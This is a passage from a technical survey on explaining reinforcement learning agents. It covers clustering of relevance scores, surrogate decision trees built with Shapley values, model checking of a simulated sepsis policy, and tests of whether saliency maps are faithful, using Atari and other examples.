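When the inputs have names, a clustering algorithm can use their relevance scores directly. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) does this in a simulation with three mobile devices and three base stations. At each step, an agent for each device chooses a station to connect to or disconnect from. Each agent receives 13 numbers, including the signal quality and load of each station.

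The agent's policy is a self-explaining network, which computes a weight for each pair of input and action in the current state. An action's score is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight for that action, plus a constant. The weights that explain a decision are therefore part of the calculation that produces it, although an ordinary neural network still computes them. A training penalty discourages weights that change abruptly between similar states.

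To compare decisions, Nowosadko and colleagues define a sway score for each input i:

sᵢ = θᵢ(a*) xᵢ − max θᵢ(a) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input's value, θᵢ(a) is its weight for action a, and a* is the chosen action. The sway score is the input's support for the chosen action minus its highest support for any other action. For example, if signal quality contributes 3 to the chosen action and 1 and 0 to the two alternatives, its sway is 3 − 1 = 2. If load contributes 1 to the chosen action and 0 and 2 to the alternatives, its sway is 1 − 2 = −1.

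The sway scores do not add up to the chosen action's winning margin, because each input is compared with its own strongest alternative, which can be a different action for each input. In this example, the three actions score 4, 1 and 2 without the constants, so the chosen action wins by 2, but the sways add up to 1. Sway scores therefore show which inputs counted for or against a choice, but not how close the choice was.

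Nowosadko and colleagues collected decisions over 18,000 time steps and clustered the sway scores separately for each action using k-means. They tried between two and six clusters and kept the number with the highest silhouette score. For one decision, this score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other decisions in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the clusters are well separated. The average sways in each cluster then serve as a typical reason for the action.

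The researchers found two clusters of relevance maps for switching the connection to the third station. In one, signal quality counted strongly for the switch, while the second station's signal and the number of devices on the third counted against it. In the other, only the device's signal from the first station and its connection to that station mattered much, which surprised the researchers. The silhouette score was 0.433, and they suspect that this second cluster is not a real group. The procedure could not have found a single cluster, because the smallest number it tried was two.

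As a check, they averaged the sway scores over the clusters and compared the resulting ranking of the inputs with those from three established methods. The ranking correlated strongly with DeepLift and input times gradient, but weakly at best with GradientSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values. Averaging removes the differences between clusters, so this comparison can't show whether the clusters are real. The agreement with input times gradient is also partly a result of the method's design. If the weights barely change between similar states, as the training penalty encourages, the gradient of an action's score is close to its weights, and multiplying it by the input gives nearly the same numbers as the sway scores.

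The agent's average return was 1.78, compared with 1.80 for an agent with an ordinary network and 1.43 for the best existing rule of thumb. A stronger penalty gave clearer clusters but lower returns, so some of the structure in the clusters may come from the penalty rather than the task.

### Choices that shape the groups

The data alone don't determine how many strategies any of these methods finds. The eigengap works when groups are well separated, but Lapuschkin and colleagues show with artificial data that it disappears when four groups overlap heavily. Zahavy and colleagues limited their automatic clustering to between 15 and 25 groups because models with more groups were too cumbersome to analyse and models with fewer were too simple. For Breakout, they marked nine clusters by hand, whereas SpRAy gave two or three. These results are compatible because "digging the tunnel" can be one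 strategy or three, depending on whether strategies are distinguished by the ball's direction.

Any method that compares maps cell by cell handles moving objects poorly. For example, three maps might each put all their relevance, a total of 1, in a single cell, with two marking the ball in different places and the third marking the paddle. Each pair of maps is √2 apart, so the distances give the algorithm no basis for grouping the two ball maps. Shrinking the maps helps only if the ball has moved by less than a cell, which is about four pixels wide on a 20 by 20 grid. The copyright tags were an easy case because they were always near the same corner.

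One remedy would be to cluster states by the share of relevance each object receives, which is the quantity an attention profile averages. The two ball maps would then be identical, but someone would have to label the objects first. The factorisation by Hilton and colleagues needs no labels and ignores position, but ignoring position can merge objects that mean different things. Their coin feature, for example, also responds to a white square in the top left corner that indicates the agent's speed.

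The distance measure can also miss a difference that matters to the agent. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which an agent must reach a ball and return. Clusters based on position mixed the outward and return journeys because the routes overlap. The clusters matched the agent's behaviour only after the researchers shifted the coordinates for the return journey, which required knowing that there were two journeys. For the Atari games, they used the DQN's activity to separate such cases.

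People name the groups after seeing them, and they don't always agree. When two researchers in Hilton and colleagues' study rated the features of the same agent, trained on 100 levels, one found 52.5% interpretable and the other 8.75%. Some labels were openly uncertain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". A name is more credible if it leads to a testable prediction, as "buzzsaw" did when the researchers removed the feature. Neither Zahavy and colleagues nor Nowosadko and colleagues tested their cluster names this way, so "hiding from the ghosts" or "switching because of signal quality" may describe what the decisions have in common without explaining why the agent made them.

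## Building a simpler model of the policy with relevance scores

A surrogate model takes a state and returns an action by a rule that a person can read. It can therefore predict which way Pac-Man will go on a new screen, which a cluster name such as "hiding from the ghosts" can't do. To build one with relevance scores, researchers record the states a trained agent visits and the actions it takes, and compute the relevance of each input in those states. They then fit a decision tree or a linear formula that predicts the actions, and measure how well it imitates the agent.

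The usual measure is agreement, which many papers call fidelity:

F = (1 / |S|) Σₛ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here π(s) is the agent's action in state s, π̂(s) is the surrogate's, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A surrogate that matches the agent in 780 of 1,000 states has an agreement of 78%. Researchers also let the surrogate play the game and compare its reward with the agent's.

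Building a simpler model of the policy doesn't require relevance scores. VIPER, a method from 2018, turns a network's policy into a decision tree without them. In one design that does use the scores, they help determine the rule, while in a later one they only accompany it.

### Shapley values that choose the training states

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue that Shapley values for single decisions can build trust but don't let a user reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour. Their method, later called SILVER, turns these values into a rule. One of their two test environments is CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every step. The state consists of the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇.

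Li and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents, recorded 100 games from each, and computed the four Shapley values for every sampled state. They used k-means to sort these lists of values, or Shapley vectors, into as many clusters as there are actions. They then looked for vectors X on the border between two clusters:

X = argmin | ‖X − μ₁‖² − ‖X − μ₂‖² |

μ₁ and μ₂ are the clusters' centres. (The original formula has no absolute value, but without one it would select a vector far from the border.) The researchers assume that the agent is undecided at these points. They had stored each vector with its state, so they could look up the corresponding states and fit a linear formula to them. For the DQN agent, they obtained:

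f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

The rule pushes the cart left if f is above zero and right otherwise. Suppose the cart is still and in the centre, and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is falling at 0.1 radians per second. Then f is about −0.17, and the rule pushes the cart to the right, under the pole. It also pushes right when the pole is upright and the cart is already right of centre. This push tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then follow it back to the centre. Without this explanation the push looks like a mistake, even though the rule is short.

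All three rules scored the maximum of 500 in each of ten test games. In MountainCar, where a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, the rules derived from PPO and A2C did better than those agents, and the rule derived from DQN did slightly worse than its agent.

The clustering step is questionable even with two actions. Suppose left is −1, right is 1, and the agent chooses each half the time. The Shapley values in a state then add up to the action, so their sum alone reveals which way the agent went. Li and colleagues use this property to prove that a boundary between the actions exists, but k-means groups vectors by distance and ignores the sum. Take four states with two inputs:

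| State | Shapley values | Sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, −0.2 | 1 | Right |
| B | −0.2, 1.2 | 1 | Right |
| C | 0.2, −1.2 | −1 | Left |
| D | −1.2, 0.2 | −1 | Left |

State A is 1.41 from C but 1.98 from B, so the best two clusters are A with C and B with D. Each cluster contains one left state and one right state, so the clusters do not separate left from right. They reflect which input favoured which direction, which could be useful for finding strategies.

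More actions make the problem worse. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, applied the method to Ms. Pac-Man and to Road Runner, an Atari game with 18 actions. They point out that one state can lie near several clusters, so distance no longer determines which action it belongs to. They therefore keep the border states but label each one with the action the agent would take there.

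This corrects the labels but leaves very little data. From 1,000 recorded games per agent, the method selects one state per pair of actions, which gives 36 states for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. The results were erratic: a surrogate for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man matched it on 82.9% of states but scored poorly, while a tree for the DQN agent in Road Runner matched it on only 54.7% and scored higher than the agent.

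### Shapley values that only describe the agent

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) again recorded 1,000 games, but they fitted the surrogate to every visited state and the agent's action in it, rather than to a selection of states. They still computed Shapley values to describe which inputs the agent depends on, but these values are "not used to sub-select the training states". One branch of their Ms. Pac-Man tree for PPO ends in a group of 76,141 states, compared with 36 states in the whole of the earlier tree.

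They compared decision trees with linear regression and logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each action a weighted score and turns the scores into probabilities. They used LunarLander in addition to the two Atari games. In LunarLander, the agent fires one of three engines, or none, to land a spacecraft gently. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

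| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

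The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing because each took the same action in every recorded state, which any surrogate can copy perfectly. Linear regression does badly because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, 1 is the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If left and right are equally likely in similar states, the regression averages 1 and 3 and outputs 2, which fires the main engine.

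ReShap would produce exactly the same surrogates without its Shapley step, so the scores don't contribute to their performance. This doesn't prove that the first design was wrong to use the scores, but it does mean that their value there needs to be demonstrated. Qian and colleagues compared the two methods on CartPole, where SILVER was first used, and found similar performance. However, the SILVER formulas they list are identical to the ones Li and colleagues published for their own agents, so they may not describe the same networks as the ReShap formulas. A better test would fit the same kind of model to a single agent's border states, to an equal number of random states, and to all states.

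Because Shapley values require so much computation, a method that uses them to select states should also show that the selection justifies the extra computation.

The scores can still help expose a bad surrogate. In LunarLander, vertical velocity had the highest Shapley values for all three agents. Yet the linear formula for the DQN agent, the surrogate with the return of −1,471%, gives vertical velocity the smallest weight of the eight inputs. That weight has an absolute value of 0.029, compared with 0.938 for horizontal velocity. Weights depend on the scale of the inputs, but the two velocities have similar scales, so the formula evidently doesn't use the inputs the way the agent does.

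Whether a person can understand the surrogate depends on its inputs. One path through the LunarLander tree for PPO amounts to firing the main engine if the craft is descending faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. A path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The Ms. Pac-Man features are outputs of a convolutional network, and nobody knows what they stand for. Qian and colleagues had a language model put the rules into words, but for the Ms. Pac-Man path it only restated the thresholds. Relevance maps that trace feature 13 back to the screen would probably be more informative.

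Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to three levels for legibility, but they measured the agreement and return in the table on the full trees. The results therefore don't show how well the shortened trees perform.

Their study with 50 participants does not settle the matter either, because it tested whether people can follow a tree, not whether they understand the agent. Participants received a Ms. Pac-Man tree and the feature values for four states, and worked out which action the tree would output. The four questions also give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree Qian and Zhao published in 2025 but not the new one.

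### What agreement and reward miss

For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the agent on 78.0% of states and logistic regression on 73.0%. But the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and logistic regression 198.4%. Agreement counts every mismatch equally, whether it wastes a little fuel or crashes the spacecraft. For an agent with Q-values, one could instead measure what each mismatch costs by the agent's own estimate:

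loss(s) = Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s))

Suppose two surrogates each disagree with the agent in two of 100 states. The first loses 0.1 in Q-value each time, and the second loses 0.1 once and 80 once. Both agree with the agent in 98% of states, but their total losses are 0.2 and 80.1. Using total loss would also avoid penalizing a surrogate for going left where the Ms. Pac-Man agent goes up-left if the two moves have the same effect. However, any errors in the Q-values would carry over to the total loss.

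High agreement between the surrogate and the agent also has to be compared with a baseline. If an agent fires the main engine in 70% of states, a surrogate that always fires it reaches 70% agreement without having learned when the agent does anything else.

Another problem is that researchers usually measure agreement on states the agent visited. Once the surrogate makes a different move, it may reach states the agent would have avoided, where nothing in its training data shows what to do. Errors can then build up, as they did when the linear formulas crashed in LunarLander.

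Letting the surrogate play catches such failures, so Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and agreement as secondary. This suits someone who wants to replace the network with a simpler policy. But in an explanation, a surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return is a warning sign, because it must be acting differently from the agent. The percentage may also exaggerate the difference. If the DQN agent averaged only 40 points, for example, 198.4% of its return would be about 79 points.

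Even a surrogate that matched every recorded action and the agent's return could base its actions on different features. When Pac-Man turns back at a junction, the tree might be using his position while the network uses the ghost's. The path through the tree fully explains the tree's decision, but it explains the agent's decision only if both depend on the same feature. Testing this would require moving the ghost and checking whether the tree and the network still agree.

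### Asking questions about the policy itself

One alternative to imitating the network is to combine it with a model of its environment. Gross (2026) does this for simulated sepsis treatment in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the ICU-Sepsis benchmark models its treatment with 716 clinical states based on about 17,000 patient records. In each state, the policy receives 47 measurements and chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

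The tool, COOL-MC, starts at admission and looks up the policy's action. It adds every state that could follow, with its probability, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, a network of states linked by fixed probabilities. Because the chain includes only the treatments the policy chooses, it has 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 when every treatment is possible. Every action in the chain comes directly from the policy, so there is no imitation error.

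For each state, COOL-MC scores each measurement's relevance by shuffling its values across patients and checking how much the policy's choice changes. It then labels the state with the highest-scoring measurement. A model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a Markov chain, can use these labels in its queries.

One query is for the probability that a patient eventually reaches a state in which the fluid dose of the previous four hours is the most important input. The model checker assigns a probability of 1 to every state with that label and 0 to every final state without it. Every other state gets the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is. Suppose 90% of patients go straight to a labelled state and the other 10% go to an unlabelled one, from which 60% later reach a labelled state and 40% recover without reaching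 one. The probability would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

For the actual policy, the answer was 1.0. The previous dose ranked first in 93.4% of states, and removing it from the network's input reduced survival more than removing any other measurement. The policy's survival probability was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model (the lowest is 0.633). An evaluation based on reward alone would therefore have revealed no problem. Other queries showed that 21.6% of patients survive without the policy ever treating them, and that 10.3% receive the maximum dose of both treatments at some point.

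The answer of 1.0 is less impressive than it sounds, because a single labelled state on a patient's path is enough and nearly all states have the label. The share of 93.4% had already shown the reliance on the previous dose. It would be more informative to query how often the patient's condition, such as an organ failure score, becomes the most important input before the patient dies. This could also be computed from the labels, but not from a plain average over states.

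Gross suspects that the policy has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient. The training suggests that the network may instead have used the previous dose as a convenient way to identify the clinical state. It first learned to copy an optimal policy, and during further training a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Because each state always has the same 47 values, the network mainly had to tell the states apart. Changing only the previous dose in a given state and checking whether the policy's choice changes with it would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the policy could fail with real patients, whose measurements don't match one of 716 fixed lists.

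The probabilities are exact only for the chain. Gross notes that grouping patients into 716 states loses clinical detail, and that the transition probabilities come from treatment records from 2001 to 2012. If doctors now give fluids differently, the link between previous dose and condition may have changed, and the proof does not cover the new situation. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. The same limit would apply to a game-playing agent. The game's own program could supply the correct transitions, but a game like Ms. Pac-Man has far too many screens to list.

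## Testing whether the joint explanation is true of the agent

Researchers cannot check an explanation against every possible Ms. Pac-Man screen, so they have to test it in parts. Suppose a summary contains five clips in which Pac-Man turns back at a junction, and the relevance maps place most of the relevance on a ghost each time. A viewer concludes that the agent recognises approaching ghosts and avoids them. This conclusion could be wrong for three reasons. The maps may not accurately show what the network responds to. The clips may not be typical of the policy, for instance if the agent runs straight into ghosts in most other corridors. Or the maps may be accurate and the clips typical, but the viewer infers the wrong strategy. For example, the agent might be following a memorised route and using the ghost's position only to track its progress.

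### Randomising the network's layers

A faithful map has to depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods for image classifiers hardly meet even this requirement. Their sanity check starts with a trained network's map of a screen. It then randomises the network's weights one layer at a time, from the output layer down to the first, and makes a new map of the same screen at each step. The maps should soon look very different from the original. If they don't, the method may be doing little more than tracing the outlines of objects.

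One way to compare two maps is Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order in which they rank the pixels:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. For example, a map might have four pixels, ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4. If randomizing the output layer changes the ranks to 1, 2, 4 and 3, ρ is 0.8, so the map has barely changed even though the network can no longer score its actions properly. If randomizing the next layer as well changes the ranks to 3, 1, 4 and 2, ρ is 0, so the new ranking is uncorrelated with the original. This map would depend on the lower layer but hardly at all on the output layer.

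Huber and colleagues ran the check on LRP-argmax, the method behind the maps in their video summaries, using 1,000 states from Ms. Pac-Man. Besides rank correlation, they used structural similarity, which compares the maps window by window, and a measure that compares the edges in them. Structural similarity stayed fairly high throughout, which they attribute to the large areas where every map is zero. The maps depended on the learned weights, but randomising the two upper layers changed them so little that Huber and colleagues conclude the maps barely distinguish between actions.

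They inferred this from the behaviour of the layers and did not measure it. A direct test would be to make a map for left and a map for right in each of the 1,000 states and compare them. If the inference is correct, a bright ghost in a clip is evidence that the ghost contributed to the chosen action's Q-value, but the ghost would probably be almost as bright in a map for the opposite action.

Huber applied the same check to perturbation methods in a benchmark first published with Limmer and André in 2022. It tests five methods: SARFA, RISE, LIME, occlusion (which covers one square patch at a time) and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The agents were DQNs for four games. DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly, so the benchmark includes agents that make many mistakes. It used 1,000 states from each game.

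Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights, but the blurring method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. To find out why, Huber tried two modified versions. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps much more dependent on the weights. Huber suspects that the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs, which a random output layer also produces. LIME's maps looked suspiciously similar only on the edge measure, probably because LIME divides the screen into the same segments whatever the network has learned, so the same edges appear in every map.

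Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a method that ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order would depend on the weights just as much as one that ranked them correctly.

### Insertion and deletion tests

An insertion test checks how a relevance map ranks the pixels. It starts with a covered screen, reveals the pixels from most to least relevant, and records the network's output after each step. With a good map, the output recovers early, so the area under the output curve is large.

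Suppose a screen has four patches, containing a ghost, Pac-Man, the score and an empty corner. One map ranks the patches in that order, and the other ranks them in reverse. The Q-value for moving left is 8 on the full screen and 0 when all four patches are covered.

| Patches revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area, as a share of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost first | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.75 |
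| Corner first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.25 |

A deletion test starts from the full screen and covers the most relevant patches first, so a good map gives a small area. Covering the ghost first gives outputs of 8, 3, 1, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.25. Covering the corner first gives an area of 0.75. Huber left out the deletion test because covering parts of a screen is so similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

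Each step of Huber's insertion test reveals 84 of the 7,056 pixel positions. The test measures either the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value on the full screen, or the action's advantage over the average action. The screen is covered with either black or random noise, so the test has four versions. Huber also scored random maps as a baseline. The table gives the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man.

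| Map method | Q-value, black cover | Q-value, noise cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blurring method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
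| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME, with SLIC segments | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches has the best Q-value score under a black cover but does worse than random maps under noise. The reverse is true with grey patches. The two methods differ only in patch colour, so ranking methods by either test alone would be misleading. SARFA has the best advantage scores, but only when its own way of altering the screen suits the test's cover. In this game, only RISE and the blurred version of SARFA beat the random maps in all four tests. Scores also vary a lot across states. Occlusion's average of 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2.

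The other games gave similar results, with some exceptions. In Space Invaders, the three versions of LIME scored slightly higher than occlusion on Q-values under a black cover. In Breakout, LIME did best in most tests. Before Huber added the grey and blurred variants, random maps had the highest advantage scores under noise in both Frostbite and Space Invaders. Huber got these results despite having chosen each method's settings for its insertion scores.

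Huber concludes that none of these methods can identify in general which part of the screen was most relevant to a decision. Each shows something narrower. With black patches or circles in Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action, while occlusion shows which mattered for the agent's estimate of how well things were going. A caption on a joint explanation could state which of these its maps show. The benchmark covers only perturbation methods, so it has no insertion scores for LRP-argmax.

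### Screens the agent never meets

A score of 3.08 is odd because the area could not exceed 1 if the output rose steadily to its value on the full screen. In many states, the network must have rated partly covered screens far above the complete one. Huber also found that the agents sometimes gave a higher value to a fully covered screen than to the original. Training does not prepare a network for a few bright pixels on a black background, so its output there may be arbitrary. A map can therefore get a high insertion score by finding pixels that produce an exaggerated output when they appear alone, whether or not they mattered in the game.

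Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, trace this problem to the way a game produces its screens. The game tracks where everything is and a drawing program turns that information into pixels, but perturbation changes the pixels directly. No game state would produce a half-blurred ghost, so the network's response to one may be weak evidence of how it responds to ordinary ghosts. Removing a feature inside the network, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun, at least leaves the screens unchanged.

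Atrey and colleagues prefer to change the game's internal state and have the game render the resulting image. The change should preserve the concept under study. For example, mirroring the wall in Breakout moves a tunnel to the other side but keeps it intact. Some changes alter more than intended. Moving Pac-Man also changes his distance from every ghost, so if the agent then acts differently, the new action could have several causes.

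Changing the game's record avoids impossible screens, but it can still produce screens that the agent never encounters in play. For example, if a Breakout agent always digs on the left, it has never had to deal with a tunnel on the right, and its response to one may be as arbitrary as its response to a blurred ghost.

### Whether the summary represents the policy

Perfect maps would not help if the clips gave a false picture of what the agent does. One possible measure is coverage, the share of recorded states that closely resemble some state in the summary:

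C = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[minⱼ d(sᵢ, tⱼ) ≤ ε]

The N recorded states are sᵢ, the summary's states are tⱼ, d is a distance measure between states, and ε is the largest distance that counts as close. If 3,200 of 10,000 recorded states are within ε of a summary state, coverage is 32%. The result is only as reliable as the distance measure, and pixel distance is a crude measure.

Some researchers use policy reconstruction to choose states for a summary, but it could also score a summary chosen by another rule. An evaluator would fit an imitation model to the states and actions in the clips, then count how often it predicts the agent's action in the rest of the recording. Five clips of 21 states contain 105 states, or about 1% of a recording of 10,000, so few models would do well. The useful baseline is therefore the accuracy of models fitted to random clips of the same total length.

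HIGHLIGHTS summaries would probably score poorly on both measures, because the algorithm is designed to pick unusual states. Weighting each wrong prediction by the resulting loss in Q-value, as one can for surrogate models, might make the reconstruction measure fairer. Neither measure tests which inputs the agent uses.

Huber's benchmark comes closest to testing whether HIGHLIGHTS selects a representative sample of states, although its purpose in using HIGHLIGHTS was to find a few states on which to compare thousands of settings for the map methods. As a trial, Huber ranked 28 versions of occlusion by their insertion scores on 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states, then checked how closely smaller sets of ten states reproduced that ranking. Ten of these sets were random and twelve came from variants of HIGHLIGHTS. The best was a HIGHLIGHTS set with a strict rule against similar states, whose rankings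 had a Spearman correlation with the full ranking of 0.96 for advantages and 0.95 for Q-values. With a lax rule, the HIGHLIGHTS states did worse than the random ones.

This is encouraging for summaries that must include varied states, but the evidence is limited. Huber picked the best of 22 sets using the same recording he judged them on, which makes the correlations look better than they would on a new recording. The trial also compared rankings of map settings, and ten states could give the correct ranking while still showing far too much relevance on ghosts.

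One could test for that directly, although neither Huber nor Huber and colleagues did so. The following procedure is a proposal based on how the methods work. First compute an LRP map for every recorded state and add up the relevance on each object. Then calculate each object's average share over the summary's states, pₒ, and over the whole recording, qₒ, and compare the two:

D = ½ Σₒ |pₒ − qₒ|

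Suppose ghosts, Pac-Man and pills have shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 in the summary but 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 in the recording. D is then 0.5, which means that half of the relevance would have to move to a different object for the profiles to match. With only five clips, some of this difference could be due to chance. To estimate how much, one could draw 1,000 random sets of five clips from the recording and calculate D for each. The sets should contain whole clips because neighbouring states resemble each other, so 105 scattered states would usually match the recording more closely than five clips do and make the chance difference look too small. If 95% of the random sets had a D below 0.2, the summary's 0.5 would be clear evidence that its maps are atypical.

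A viewer could use a large D to judge how far to generalise, and a label such as "ghosts receive 60% of the relevance in these clips and 10% overall" would fit on the screen. However, the comparison would miss an error that affects every map equally, because both profiles come from the same map method and the error would cancel out. It also covers only states that the agent reached under its own policy, since the recording contains no others.

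### Whether the inferred strategy is right

Atrey and colleagues reviewed how researchers drew conclusions from relevance maps of reinforcement learning agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 separate claims, all about Atari games. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 claims (87%), they also explained the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three (7%).

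In two of the three cases, Annasamy and Sycara modified the game. Their maps suggested that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pill next to its usual path. The agent ignored it. In Space Invaders, their agent preferred to shoot from the far left, and it kept doing so when they inverted the aliens' formation, although shooting from there no longer cleared the aliens. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent did not understand the need for oxygen. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

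Beylier and colleagues later cited the 7% as a general weakness of the field. The figure matches the table of claims, but it covers only 11 papers from 2015 to 2019, so it can't show how common such tests are now. It also measures only whether researchers looked for more evidence, so many of the untested claims may still be correct.

Some claims are difficult to test. Atrey and colleagues give the example of Zahavy and colleagues' claim that their Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy, and ask what observation could show that a network had not "misunderstood" something. The claim becomes testable if it predicts behaviour. If the network treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should leave its action unchanged. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in a form that allows such a test, by specifying which objects are relevant, what the agent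 has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour results.

They then tested three such claims on agents trained with A2C. The tests used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's record. They made the maps using gradients, blurring, and masking of whole objects.

The tunnel in the wall is often bright in relevance maps of Breakout, which led to the claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the wall, first alone and then with the ball and paddle, and in further trials by shifting the bricks sideways. The relevance did not follow the tunnel. It was weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness apparently depended on location as much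 as on the tunnel.

This is good evidence that the agent has no general concept of a tunnel, but weaker evidence about what it does in the games it normally plays. An agent could aim reliably at the one tunnel it always digs and still fail to aim at a tunnel placed elsewhere. The researchers also measured relevance in the altered games but not where the ball went, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent was aiming at anything.

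The other two claims concern Amidar, in which the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. In the relevance maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. The agent might have been using the score to track its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the displayed score, which were resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and counting it down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of each and followed the first 1,000 steps.

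The changes to the score reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the maps assigned the score much the same relevance each time. The drop in reward shows that the maps correctly marked the score as important. However, the maps could not show what the agent used the score for, or which changes would reduce its reward most.

The four correlations between the change in reward and the change in relevance were at most 0.27 for maps made by masking objects. The main text calls all but one of them insignificant, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three. This discrepancy matters little to the conclusion, because a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation. The p-values are also probably too small, since consecutive steps of a game are not independent. Part of the relationship may come from the procedure. After a death,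 the researchers set the relevance to zero and the reward stopped rising, so both began to differ from the original game at the same moment.

For the last claim, Atrey and colleagues had noticed that enemies seemed brighter when they were close, as one would expect if the agent watches for them. They measured distance and relevance for five enemies over 1,000 frames and report no correlation, but their own figures are less clear-cut. In maps made by blurring, all five enemies tended to be brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, relevance barely changed. Only one enemy showed a significant effect with blurring, a correlation of −0.13, and none did with masking. This makes the intervention more valuable, because the recorded games alone would have supported the claim. Distance probably varied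 with something else, such as where in the maze the encounters took place.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that relevance maps are tools for exploring, not for explaining. Their results show that claims that look obvious on the screen can be false, and that the maps don't indicate when this happens. They tested two games and chose the type of agent arbitrarily, so the results don't show how often claims of this kind are false.

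A joint explanation can lead to the same mistake, possibly more easily, because five clips that agree can look like five confirmations even though one rule selected them all. The same remedy applies. For the clips at the junction, the claim would be that because ghosts are relevant, the agent has learned to recognise approaching ghosts, and that this makes it turn back. To test this, one could replay the junction 100 times with the ghost approaching and 100 times with the ghost elsewhere. If Pac-Man turned back 95 times in the first case and 90 in the second, the ghost's approach would explain very little of the turning back, even if the ghost was bright in the clips.

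### Responses since 2025

Beylier and colleagues accept most of this criticism but think the maps can be reliable enough for studying how agents learn if used carefully. They present the precautions in their attention profile experiments as a general framework. These precautions are measuring relevance per object, comparing agents on the same screens, repeating the measurement with other map methods, and testing behaviour, for instance by recolouring the bricks in Breakout.

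The framework also tracks the profile during training, using a fixed set of screens so that any change must come from the weights. This resembles a sanity check, but with training in place of randomisation, and a method that only traced outlines would fail it. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that profiles alone can't establish whether the policy uses what the maps mark, so that evidence must come mostly from behavioural tests. A claim that the agent is aiming at or avoiding something would need a test that measures that behaviour.

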